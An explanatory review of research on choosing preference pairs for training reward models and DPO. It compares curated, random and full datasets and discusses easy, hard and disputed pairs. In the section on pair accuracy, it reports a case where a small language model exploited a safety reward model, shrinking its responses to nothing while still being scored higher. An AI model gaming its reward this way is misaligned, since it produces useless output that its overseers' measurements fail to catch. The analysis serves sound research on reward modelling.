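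Reasoning also accounts for most of the drop in accuracy on the Skywork data. The full dataset gave 83.5% in that category, while every 10% subset, however it was chosen, gave between 61% and 65%. In the other three categories, the curated 10% subset beat the full dataset by 2 to 9 points. Someone who needs a reward model for conversation could reasonably prefer the curated subset, but for mathematics they should keep the whole dataset.

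### Length, subset size and cost

The implied reward is a sum over every token of a response, so the rule might just favour long ones. Qi and colleagues tested this by training a model on the longest 10% of the Skywork pairs. That model scored 73.0%, which is 1.1 points above the random subset, while their rule gained 4.0 points. The responses their rule selected were also only about 7% longer than the dataset's average, so length can explain at most a small part of the gain. When they divided each implied reward by response length before ranking, the score fell to 74.2%, still 2.3 points above random.

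They tried other subset sizes on SHP, but without random subsets to match:

| Share of SHP kept | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench total | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

From 10% upwards the totals differ by little more than a point, so the paper's recommendation to keep 10% to 15% rests on differences that could be noise. The drop at 5% is much larger. Too little data is unlikely to be the only reason, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and a random 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 70.2%. The lowest-ranked 5% are the pairs whose labels conflict most strongly with the scoring model's scores, and many of those labels may be wrong. Training on a random 5% would show whether selection does worse than random at that size.

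The size-matched comparison also doesn't count the time spent scoring. On the Skywork data, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth and then training a language model on it with DPO took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything. Training on a random two-thirds of the pairs, with no scoring, would also take roughly 83 minutes. Qi and colleagues didn't compare the selected tenth with a random two-thirds, which would probably lose much less performance relative to the full data than a random tenth.

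Selecting data may not save any computation for the small, two-billion-parameter reward model. Scoring a pair takes four passes through eight-billion-parameter models. Training on a pair takes about as much computation as six passes through the two-billion-parameter model, by the usual rule of thumb that training on a response takes three times as much computation as running the model on it. Scoring the dataset would then take at least as much computation as training on all of it once. But the scores can be reused, so this matters less to someone who plans to train many models.

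### Filtering with an off-the-shelf reward model

*Atla Selene Mini* used a much simpler rule in its size-matched comparison, removing examples that ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, scored below a threshold. The developers measured accuracy on held-out preference pairs and, for tasks with numerical grades, the correlation between the trained model's grades and the reference grades.

The advantage over random subsets varied between datasets, as it did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The developers used ArmoRM to filter only four of their largest datasets, because they expected quality to vary a lot in those, and they chose a threshold for each after trial runs. Filtering a typical preference dataset with a fixed threshold would probably work less well. Their model also generates written critiques and verdicts, unlike an ordinary reward model, so the sizes of its gains may not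 transfer to ordinary reward models.

### "Less is more" without a random subset

The best-known claims that a small, well-chosen preference dataset beats a large one come from a team at Skywork AI, but none of them was tested against a random subset of the same size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, selected about 80,000 pairs from public datasets. Qi and colleagues later used a cleaned version of this collection, so their Skywork experiment selects from data that had already been selected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million.

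| Smaller or curated data | Compared with | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 selected pairs | The 378,000 pairs they came from | 92.5 against 91.8 (8B model); 93.8 against 92.6 (27B model) |
| The same 80,000 pairs | A different collection of 700,000 | 92.5 against 86.9; 93.8 against 88.1 |
| The best of 39 public datasets | A combination of public datasets | 69.4 against 68.9 |
| Pairs that passed a human-guided filter | The same pool without the filter | 79.0 against 72.2 |
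| 290,000 curated pairs | An earlier open reward model with 70 billion parameters | Ahead of the larger model |

The first two rows give RewardBench scores, and the others are averages over several benchmarks. The last row compares different models trained on different data, so it can't isolate the effect of selection. The third row is weak evidence because 36 of the 39 datasets scored below the combination, and the best of 39 scores will usually be half a point too high.

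The first row is the closest to a proper test, because the smaller set comes from the larger one. Most of the original 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two responses, then kept the top 30% in mathematics and in coding and the top 10% of everything else. For safety data, they kept only pairs that had adversarial prompts and that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly.

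The effect of selection could be larger or smaller than the reported gains of 0.7 and 1.2 points over the full set. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, random reduction always lowered accuracy. If it would have done so here too, the effect of selection is larger than the reported gains. But the amount of training also differed. The 2024 paper describes the runs as having the same number of updates, yet both used two epochs, which at the stated batch size of 128 means about 1,300 updates for the selected pairs and 5,900 for the full set. If the longer run overfitted, a random 80,000 pairs might also have beaten the full set, which would make the effect of selection smaller than the reported gains.

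The selection also cut Magpie's share of the data from about 93% to 73%, which gave the smaller human-labelled and bias-correcting datasets more influence. Comparing the selected data with a random subset in the same proportions would show how much the ArmoRM scores added beyond this change in the mix.

About 5,000 prompts in the selected data overlapped with RewardBench prompts, which would normally inflate the scores. But when the team removed the overlapping pairs and retrained, the averages rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. The team suggests that the preferences in the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's. However, the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the data wasn't the only change, and the team didn't remove 5,000 random pairs for comparison.

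### What the 40-million-pair project holds constant

The curation in Skywork-Reward-V2 adds information that a simple ranking rule doesn't have. People first used search engines and other tools to verify a relatively small number of pairs. Language models then judged many more, using similar human-verified pairs as examples in the prompt. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, looked for pairs resembling the ones it got wrong, and sent those for annotation. Reward models trained on the annotated pairs later filtered tens of millions of pairs.

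Liu and colleagues tested the curation by training one series of models on all the accumulated pairs and another on only the pairs that passed the filter. Both series used the same training recipe, but the filtered sets were smaller, and the comparison didn't include random subsets of the same size. After eight rounds, the filtered data gave a score of 79.0%, compared with 72.2% for the unfiltered data.

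Even so, size is unlikely to explain most of this 6.8-point gap. The unfiltered series started at 70.0% and gained only 2.2 points as the pool grew over the eight rounds. Later, adding 12 million more uncurated pairs didn't raise the model's accuracy above its starting point. If uncurated data gives about the same accuracy at every size, a random subset should too. This isn't conclusive, because each round added pairs that resembled the reward model's errors, so the early pools weren't random samples of the later ones.

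Flipping labels gives firmer evidence. When the team flipped the labels on pairs that had failed the filter and added those pairs back, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 83.0%, which is 10.8 points above the unfiltered data. Adding them back brings the dataset closer to its original size, so even less of this lead comes from having fewer pairs. The lead comes largely from correcting labels, which a selection rule can't do.

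Human checks suggest that the pool contained many wrong labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels the final filter kept and with 92% of its reversals. If the checked pairs divide in the same proportions as the finished dataset, with 26 million kept and 14 million rejected, people would agree with only about 59% of the original labels. A random subset would have about the same rate, and tuning would not raise it to the filtered subset's 86%.

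The gains were far smaller without human guidance. Filtering with only language models and the team's best reward model gave 74.2% after eight rounds, two points above the unfiltered data. That gain is close to the selection effects Qi and colleagues found with an automatic rule, although the benchmarks differ. In a separate experiment on only the first round, the team started with a small filtered dataset and added unverified pairs drawn at random. Filtering the added pairs with language models improved the score by 0.1 points, which the team says may be due to chance. The random arm was larger than the filtered ones, so this comparison isn't size-matched either.

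The most careful control was in a test of annotation methods. The team prepared three sets of pairs with similar mixes of tasks and confirmed that reward models trained on them scored within 0.6 points of each other. The same annotators then curated each set with a different procedure. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points to a starting model that scored 71.0%, a gain within the initial spread. Adding notes on the task and on what a good response needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. Some of this could still reflect how many pairs each procedure kept, but the difference between 0.4 and 3.2 points is hard to attribute to the original data.

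### Choosing which pairs to label

Curation normally selects from pairs that people have already labelled. In active learning, an algorithm instead chooses which unlabelled pairs people will label, and the natural comparison is with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. Because the algorithm chooses pairs before they are labelled, it can't gain by discarding wrong labels, and any advantage must come from choosing pairs whose labels are more useful for training.

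Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose to ask about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Their algorithm estimates each pair's reward difference along with a confidence interval, and calculates

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − absolute value of the estimated difference.

For example, one pair might have an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another 0.2 ± 0.6. The first pair's interval is wider, but it runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the model's estimate already identifies the preferred response, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.5. The second pair's interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8 and includes zero, so its remaining uncertainty is 0.4 and the algorithm selects that pair for labeling.

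Zhao and Jun analyse an idealised case with d unrelated comparisons, where all but one are clear and the last has a small reward difference ε. A standard method that reduces uncertainty everywhere queries them almost evenly, much as random querying would, and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of d + 1/ε², because it stops querying the clear comparisons early. With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Real preference data won't fit this case exactly, because what a model learns from one pair also informs its estimates for others.

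They tested the algorithm on Anthropic's human preference data with 50 independent runs, far more than any other comparison here. Each run split the data afresh, and each method chose pairs to label in batches of 50. The new algorithm was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than random querying and four established active methods. D-optimal design, which chooses pairs that cover the data, did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which always chooses the pairs the model is least sure about, started slowly but nearly caught up.

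The trained reward models also chose the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two stronger reward models scored their choices. With the new algorithm, the choices scored higher on average than with any other method, including random querying, at all three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In all these tests on real data, Zhao and Jun kept the language model frozen and trained only a linear scoring layer. That makes 50 runs practical and the confidence intervals easy to calculate. Training most reward models updates the whole network, which changes how it represents every pair as the labels come in. The intervals would then be less reliable, and the advantage over random querying might shrink.

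## Which pairs are worth keeping: easy, hard or disputed?

Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and Zhao and Jun ask annotators about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Other teams keep the pairs with the widest gaps and also report gains. The Bradley-Terry model gives some support to both choices, because labels on close pairs are less reliable but also harder to predict, and therefore more informative.

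### What a label is worth near a tie

Suppose annotators choose between two responses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Then 45% of labels go against the true order when the true reward gap is 0.2, compared with about 5% when the gap is 3.

By one standard measure, the near tie is still the better pair to label. One label's information about the size of the gap is p(1 − p), which is largest when the gap is zero. It is 0.25 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so one label on the near tie narrows the estimate as much as five or six on the wide-gap pair. Annotators nearly always choose the better response whether the gap is 3 or 5, so their labels are little help in telling those gaps apart.

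Qi and colleagues argue that near ties also produce larger updates than pairs with wide positive gaps, but these updates can cancel out when labels disagree. At the start of training, if a model scores all responses equally, every label produces an update of the same size. Of 100 labels on the near tie, 55 push the model one way and 45 the other, so the net effect is that of 10 labels. On the wide-gap pair, it is that of 90. The model therefore learns faster from wide-gap pairs at first, but gains little from them once it has learned the obvious differences.

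A reward model also doesn't learn each pair's gap separately. It learns which qualities people value and applies that to new responses. Suppose responses differ only in clarity, and the reward is clarity multiplied by an unknown weight whose true value is 1. The information that one label gives about the weight is then gap² × p(1 − p):

| True reward gap | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
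| Labels against the true order | 45% | 27% | 8% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Information about the pair's own gap | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Information about the weight on clarity | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

A comparison gives the most information about the weight when the gap between the two responses is 2.4. Comparing two equally clear responses gives almost no evidence about whether people value clarity, and when the gap is very wide, the choice is so predictable that it adds little information.

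A near tie is more useful when two qualities offset each other. If one response is much clearer and the other much more polite, the labels show how people trade clarity against politeness. Pairs in which one response is both clearer and more polite can't show that.

### The case for easy pairs

Real labels are noisy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and, for each pair, averaged the ten gaps between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. The average was 0.003 for a pair in which a user asked for help with a running routine and both responses asked what kind the user wanted. It was 9.16 for a pair in which a user asked for a singer's home address, and the preferred response refused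 while the rejected one gave an address. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models' average scores contradicted those labels even though the models were trained on them.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by average gap, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other six models did much better, though the one trained on the widest gaps wasn't the best. All the tenths were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the differences.

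Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, compared wide-gap pairs with random subsets of the same size. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by absolute reward gap and kept the widest 40% to 90%. Despite the paper's title, reward models trained on the filtered and random subsets had similar pair accuracy on 1,000 test pairs. Filtering improved only "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model assigns to the labelled preference.

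Calibrated accuracy depends on how spread out the scores are. If a model scores the preferred response one point higher on 70% of the test pairs and one point lower on the rest, its calibrated accuracy is 59%. Doubling every score raises that to 65% without changing the order of any pair. Training on pairs with wide gaps probably spreads the scores, so the gain in calibrated accuracy isn't evidence of better ranking.

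Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is also incomplete. They calculate the squared error from using one label's loss in place of the average loss over many annotators, and conclude that it falls as gaps widen. For a pair whose label follows the true order, this error is (1 − p)² × gap², where p is the probability of that label. Their conclusion treats the two factors as separate, but p also depends on the gap. The error is 0.008 at a gap of 0.2, 0.072 at 1 and 0.020 at 3, so the near tie has the smallest error of the three.

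The filter did help the language models later trained with these reward models. At the best subset size for each method, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were 6 to 9 points higher with the filtered subsets than with the random ones.

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for choosing pairs with wide gaps. Random errors in the labels make responses look more alike than they are, which shrinks the fitted scores towards zero. Pairs with wide measured gaps tend to be ones where the error exaggerated the difference, so selecting them stretches the scores again. But rescaling the scores doesn't change pair accuracy, so this argument gives little reason to expect better ranking.

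Their method, BeeS, combines the reward gap from an off-the-shelf reward model with the gap implied by a small DPO-trained model. It converts each gap into an estimated probability that the label is right. If the two probabilities are a and b, then

combined probability = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If the two scores are a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the combined score is 0.93. It falls to 0.5 if b is 0.1, and to 0 if b is 0. A very low score from one scorer is therefore enough to exclude a pair.

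Deng and colleagues used DPO to train language models on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways, then had GPT-4 judge the models' answers:

| Training pairs | TL;DR (summaries) | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Reward model: widest positive gaps | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward model: gaps near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward model: most negative gaps | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
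| DPO model: widest positive gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| DPO model: gaps near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| DPO model: most negative gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Near ties did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and the most negative gaps did worse still. The widest positive gaps beat random pairs in four of the six, and BeeS beat them on all three datasets. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) finds the same trend in three subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 5,000 pairs, grouped by the difference between the two responses' ratings. But these results are win rates for language models, and Lin and colleagues show that win rates can rise without any change in pair accuracy.

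Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues studied both reward models and language models in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* They assumed access to an oracle reward model that gives the true reward gaps, to keep scoring errors from affecting the comparison. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, particularly with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or exceeded the full dataset.

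Their abstract reports no comparison with a random 20%, so the effect of selection is unknown. Shen and colleagues found with HH-RLHF that a random fifth can also come close to the full dataset. Easy pairs could beat hard ones without beating a random mixture of both.

### When easy pairs stop being enough

The best gap in quality between paired responses may depend on how many pairs there are. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets that pair the best of N responses with another response to the same prompt. A larger N gives wider gaps but less variety. If a dataset only compares the best of five responses with the worst, it contains no direct evidence about how the middle three rank.

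In their synthetic experiment, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to ten points more accurate than N = 8. Cleaner labels may partly explain why a large N did better with few pairs. The researchers drew the rejected response separately, so it sometimes had a higher true reward than the chosen one, but this happened less often with a large N.

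With real text, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but N = 2 never moved ahead on larger datasets. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that accuracy on their real test pairs may have depended less on broad coverage. The reward model that served as the truth always scored the preferred response higher in this experiment, so avoiding wrong labels can't explain why wide gaps helped on small datasets. Wide gaps therefore seem most useful to a group with a few hundred pairs, provided the scorer measures that group's preferences correctly.

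Model strength may also affect which pairs are worth keeping. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues that pairs become harmful when their difficulty exceeds the model's capacity. Deng and colleagues' results with Llama 3 are consistent with this. They tested a rule that keeps pairs whose two responses fit the prompt about equally well. For a model that had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training, these pairs raised win rates by 2.3 to 5.5 points over random pairs. For a less developed version, the differences ranged from −1.6 to +1.6 points.

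### What counts as hard

Some of the disagreement comes from using "hard" for two kinds of pairs: those whose responses are about equally good, and those where the scoring model scores the rejected response higher. The second kind is better described as disputed. Deng and colleagues found that the training loss fell as quickly on pairs where the rejected response scored highest relative to the chosen one as on pairs where it scored lowest, but stayed high on near ties. A language model can therefore learn disputed labels easily, even though they contradict the scorer.

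The published rules treat the two differently:

| Rule | Near ties | Wide gap, scorer agrees with label | Wide gap, scorer contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Keeps after the disputed pairs | Removes | Keeps first |
| Lin and colleagues | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| BeeS | Removes | Keeps | Removes |
| Wang and colleagues | Softens the labels | Keeps | Flips the label |

Lin and colleagues keep disputed pairs with a wide gap because they use the gap's absolute value, while Qi and colleagues keep them because they use its sign.

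Qi and colleagues' good results are surprising given which pairs they put first. A reward model trained on Wang and colleagues' lowest tenth of HH-RLHF did worse than guessing, but a model trained on Qi and colleagues' lowest tenth of the same dataset beat one trained on a random tenth and reached about 70% on RewardBench. Mostly reversed labels couldn't produce that result, so most of the labels Qi and colleagues selected must agree with RewardBench about which responses are better.

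One likely reason is that the papers used different scorers. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on HH-RLHF itself, so a negative gap marks a label that breaks the dataset's pattern. Qi and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model, whose disagreement with a label may reflect the model's own quirks. Deng and colleagues' results on HH-RLHF fit this explanation. The pairs with the most negative gaps gave a win rate of 70% when an off-the-shelf reward model scored them, but 32% when the scorer had trained on a sample of the dataset. On the other two datasets, however, the pairs with the most negative gaps did serious damage with both scorers.

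The size of the selection probably also matters. Deng and colleagues kept only the 2,000 most extreme pairs, while Qi and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset, so the worst labels made up a smaller share of their selection. When Qi and colleagues kept only the lowest 5% of SHP, accuracy fell sharply.

They also tested SDPO, the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which favours pairs with wide gaps. It beat the random tenth by 0.4 to 1.8 points on the four main datasets, a smaller gain than their own rule achieved. So two nearly opposite rules both beat random selection. SDPO may help by avoiding bad labels and their rule by avoiding redundant pairs, or the random baseline may have been weak.

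### Mistake or difference in preference?

For a reward model meant to serve a particular group, the disputed pairs matter most. Suppose a group labels 1,000 pairs. It shares the general population's preferences on 900 of them and has the opposite preference on the other 100. In both sets, 85% of the labels are correct, meaning they match what most of the group prefers. A reward model that predicts the general population's preferences perfectly will contradict 220 labels, of which 135 are mistakes on the shared pairs and 85 are correct labels on the pairs where the group differs.

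| Treatment of disputed pairs | Remaining labels that are right | Right where the group differs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 85% | 85% |
| Delete them | 98% | 0% |
| Flip their labels | 90% | 0% |
| Keep only them | 39% | 100% |

Deleting the disputed pairs makes the data much cleaner overall, but leaves only the 15 mistaken labels on the group's 100 distinctive pairs. Flipping the disputed labels also improves the overall figure, but erases every correct label on those 100 pairs. Keeping only the disputed pairs preserves the distinctive preferences, but mistakes then make up an even larger share of the data. SCPO's filter is closest to this last option.

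Cleaning methods often assume that a contradicted label is wrong. *RLTHF* (2025), which presents a method for directing human annotators to the pairs that most need them, trained a reward model on all the human labels and flipped those the model contradicted, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the TL;DR summaries. It treated the result as the ground truth for all its experiments. Language models trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals, which suggests that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. But a benchmark that uses the flipped labels can't detect the loss of a minority's preferences.

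*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that each pair's label is reversed, using features such as response length and the reward gap. A group of annotators that consistently disagrees with the model could still appear to be making many mistakes.

Accuracy on a general test set doesn't resolve the question. Wang and colleagues interpret the below-chance results of their lowest tenths as a sign of incorrect labels, which is probably often right. But a reward model trained only on the 85 correct disputed labels in the example would also do badly on test pairs labelled by the majority. Wang and colleagues' check with GPT-4 has the same limitation. GPT-4's choices matched 96% of the labels on the 500 validation pairs with the widest positive gaps, 54% on those near zero and 16% on the 500 with the most negative gaps. So GPT-4 and the reward models tend to favour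 the same responses, but this could be because both reflect the majority's preference.

### How repeat labels can help

The most direct test is to show the same pair to more people from the same group. In the death-penalty example, the South African participant preferred the answer that gave a figure. If other South Africans choose the other answer, the original label was a mistake or an individual taste. If they also choose the answer with the figure, people from elsewhere need to label the pair. If those people choose it too, the general reward model is wrong about the pair. If they don't, that is evidence of a difference between the groups.

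Asking the original participant again is cheaper and would catch misclicks. It wouldn't separate that person's taste from the group's.

The number of labels needed depends on how strongly the group agrees. If 80% of its members prefer one response, a majority of five randomly chosen members will identify it 94% of the time. If only 60% do, five members will identify it 68% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 labels. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the share who prefer a response to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 97 labels for a single pair. PRISM can't provide these repeated labels for the same pair because it includes only 61 residents of Israel and its participants rated only the responses in their own conversations.

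Researchers can roughly estimate how many disputes are mistakes by relabeling a random sample of the disputed pairs. Five new labels on each of 100 pairs would take 500 labels in total. The estimate could be enough to decide whether a group's disputed pairs are generally worth keeping, even if many individual pairs remain unclear.

Without new labels, a researcher can train on some participants' pairs and test on other participants' pairs to check whether the preferences carry over between members of the group. The test has to include all of the other participants' pairs, because a model that reverses the general reward model's scores would get 100% accuracy on the disputed pairs alone, even if every disputed label were a mistake.

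## Does the advantage over random data carry over to the trained language model?

Qi and colleagues found that training on a curated tenth of the data produces better reward models than training on a random tenth, but most developers care about reward models only because they help produce better language models. To test more directly whether curation improves the language model, researchers often train one on the preference pairs with DPO, which uses the same loss as reward models but replaces each response's score with its implied reward.

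### Why accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee a good language model

Pair accuracy measures a reward model on a fixed set of test pairs, while reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that never appear in the test. Suppose one reward model gets 30% of the test pairs wrong, all of them between decent answers of similar quality. Another gets 10% wrong but gives its highest scores to empty responses. The second has better pair accuracy, but a language model trained to maximise its scores will learn to give empty responses.

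*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this from training Gemma-2B, a small language model, on preference labels from Beaver-7B, a safety-focused reward model. The average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, and from step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver-7B still scored the trained model's responses higher than the original model's more than 70% of the time.

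DPO can also rank a pair correctly while making both responses less likely. If the preferred response becomes half as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the implied reward gap is β × log 5, or 0.16 when β is 0.1. The gap is positive, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the lost probability has moved to other responses, and the pair contains no information about their quality.

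Better language models don't require better pair accuracy either, as Lin and colleagues' experiment with wide-gap pairs showed.

### Smaller datasets sometimes help DPO

Qi and colleagues ran DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with the full data, their curated tenth and a random tenth of each of their four main datasets. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. Subtracting win rates instead of accuracies gives the reduction and selection effects:

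| Dataset | Win rate | Curated 10% | Full | Random 10% | Reduction effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Length-controlled | 17.92 | 17.84 | 16.58 | −1.26 | +1.34 |
| SHP | Plain | 16.74 | 16.52 | 15.49 | −1.03 | +1.25 |
| Skywork | Length-controlled | 20.56 | 18.13 | 19.60 | +1.47 | +0.96 |
| Skywork | Plain | 19.38 | 17.54 | 18.57 | +1.03 | +0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Length-controlled | 18.41 | 18.44 | 17.53 | −0.91 | +0.88 |
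| UltraFeedback | Plain | 19.52 | 16.82 | 17.49 | +0.67 | +2.03 |
| RLHFlow | Length-controlled | 19.85 | 18.74 | 18.57 | −0.17 | +1.28 |
| RLHFlow | Plain | 19.44 | 17.93 | 18.13 | +0.20 | +1.31 |

The selection effect is positive in every row, as it was for reward models. The reduction effect was always negative for reward models, but here it is positive in half the rows. On Skywork, the curated tenth beats the full data by 2.43 points on the length-controlled measure, and 1.47 of those points come from using less data. On plain win rate, the random tenth beats the full data on three of the four datasets.

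SHP is the exception, because its random tenth does worse than the full data on both measures. This is probably not because the tenth has too few pairs. SHP is the largest of the four datasets, and a tenth of it is about 38,500 pairs, six times as many as a tenth of UltraFeedback.

Qi and colleagues report that their subset beats the full data in 88% of these DPO comparisons (seven of eight). A random subset beats it in four. Qi and colleagues suggest that their method does better with DPO than with reward models because it ranks pairs by a DPO-based score. This can't explain why random subsets also did better against the full data with DPO than with reward models.

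Training on a random tenth of the Skywork data instead of all of it lowered reward model accuracy by 6.2 points but raised the language model's length-controlled win rate by 1.5 points. Most of the lost accuracy was in mathematics and code, which probably matter less on AlpacaEval because its requests are mostly general. The two experiments also used different base models, so the task isn't the only difference between them.

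The ranking of selection methods changed too. For reward models, random selection had the lowest total of the five methods on all four datasets. With DPO, it had a higher length-controlled win rate than ZIP on two datasets, DiverseEvol on three, and SDPO on three, and it tied with SDPO on the fourth. A selection method that helps a reward model may therefore not help a language model trained on the same kind of data.

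All these differences are small relative to the test's sampling error. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate of 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing models on the same instructions reduces the error in the difference, but no single selection effect in the table is convincing, and Qi and colleagues report no repeated runs. The main evidence for their rule is that it had the highest win rate of the five methods in all eight rows.

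### Choosing pairs while the model trains

A study by Oh, Lee and colleagues tested selection in online DPO, where the language model generates new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. They compared random pairs with an active learning method that first chooses the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the widest implied reward gaps, regardless of which response has the higher reward. Both approaches used the same number of labels and 625 training steps, and the team ran each three times.

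They trained four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, to three versions of GPT-5. In general, the judge that labelled the pairs also compared the trained model with the model from before DPO. Some of the win rates, with standard deviations over the three runs, were:

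| Prompts | Language model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver-7B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 |
| General instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 |

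Random selection had a higher average than the active method in 17 of the 27 combinations tested. It was ahead in all six that used a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. The active method also took about 20 times as long, with each round of selection and training taking 181 seconds instead of nine.

Most of the active method's large wins came in settings where results from random selection varied widely between runs. With Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, random selection lowered average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while the active method left it unchanged. Those figures are consistent with two ordinary runs and one that lost roughly 30 points. Oh, Lee and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile settings. But one collapse in three runs is weak evidence, and the active method itself became unstable in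 the last row of the table.

According to the paper, random selection does well because the current model's responses are already informative, so most pairs are worth labelling. Another possible reason is that selection had no wrong labels to remove, because the judge that labelled the pairs also defined success. Zhao and Jun's active method beat random querying even though it couldn't remove wrong labels either. It chose pairs whose winner was uncertain rather than pairs with wide gaps.

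The authors acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on models with at most seven billion parameters and prompts from two datasets. The experiment also has no equivalent of training on a full dataset, so it measures only the effect of selection.

### A larger advantage when labels conflict

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found that selecting data had a much larger effect. They used UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately on aspects such as honesty and helpfulness, to build a dataset in which each pair's label reflects only one aspect. Some of these labels contradict the overall preference, because the more honest response, for example, can still be worse overall.

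Their rule trains a small reward model for each aspect, then estimates how the other aspects would judge each pair. It keeps the pairs on which the other aspects agree most strongly with the label. They trained Llama3.1-8B with DPO and reported these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Curated | Full | Random | Reduction effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 30% kept | 26.1 | 21.1 | 19.6 | −1.6 | +6.6 |
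| UltraFeedback with more conflicts, 30% kept | 24.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 | +2.4 | +5.9 |
| HelpSteer, 50% kept | 12.1 | 10.0 | 8.5 | −1.5 | +3.6 |

Raising the level of conflict from 10% to 30% (second row) lowered the full-data win rate by almost five points but the random subset's by less than one, so the reduction effect changed from negative to positive. Overfitting to the conflicting labels would produce this pattern. But the plain win rates don't show this reversal, since at 30% conflict they were 13.4 for the full data and 13.2 for the random subset.

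Zhang and colleagues also tested their rule on private data from Taobao Live, an online shopping service. The model trained on the 30% of pairs that the rule ranked highest had a win score of 1.43, where 1 means equal to the model before DPO. Training on a random 30% gave 1.18, and training on the lowest-ranked 30%, as a control, gave 0.48. Training on all the data gave 1.33. This is good evidence that the rule separates useful pairs from harmful ones.

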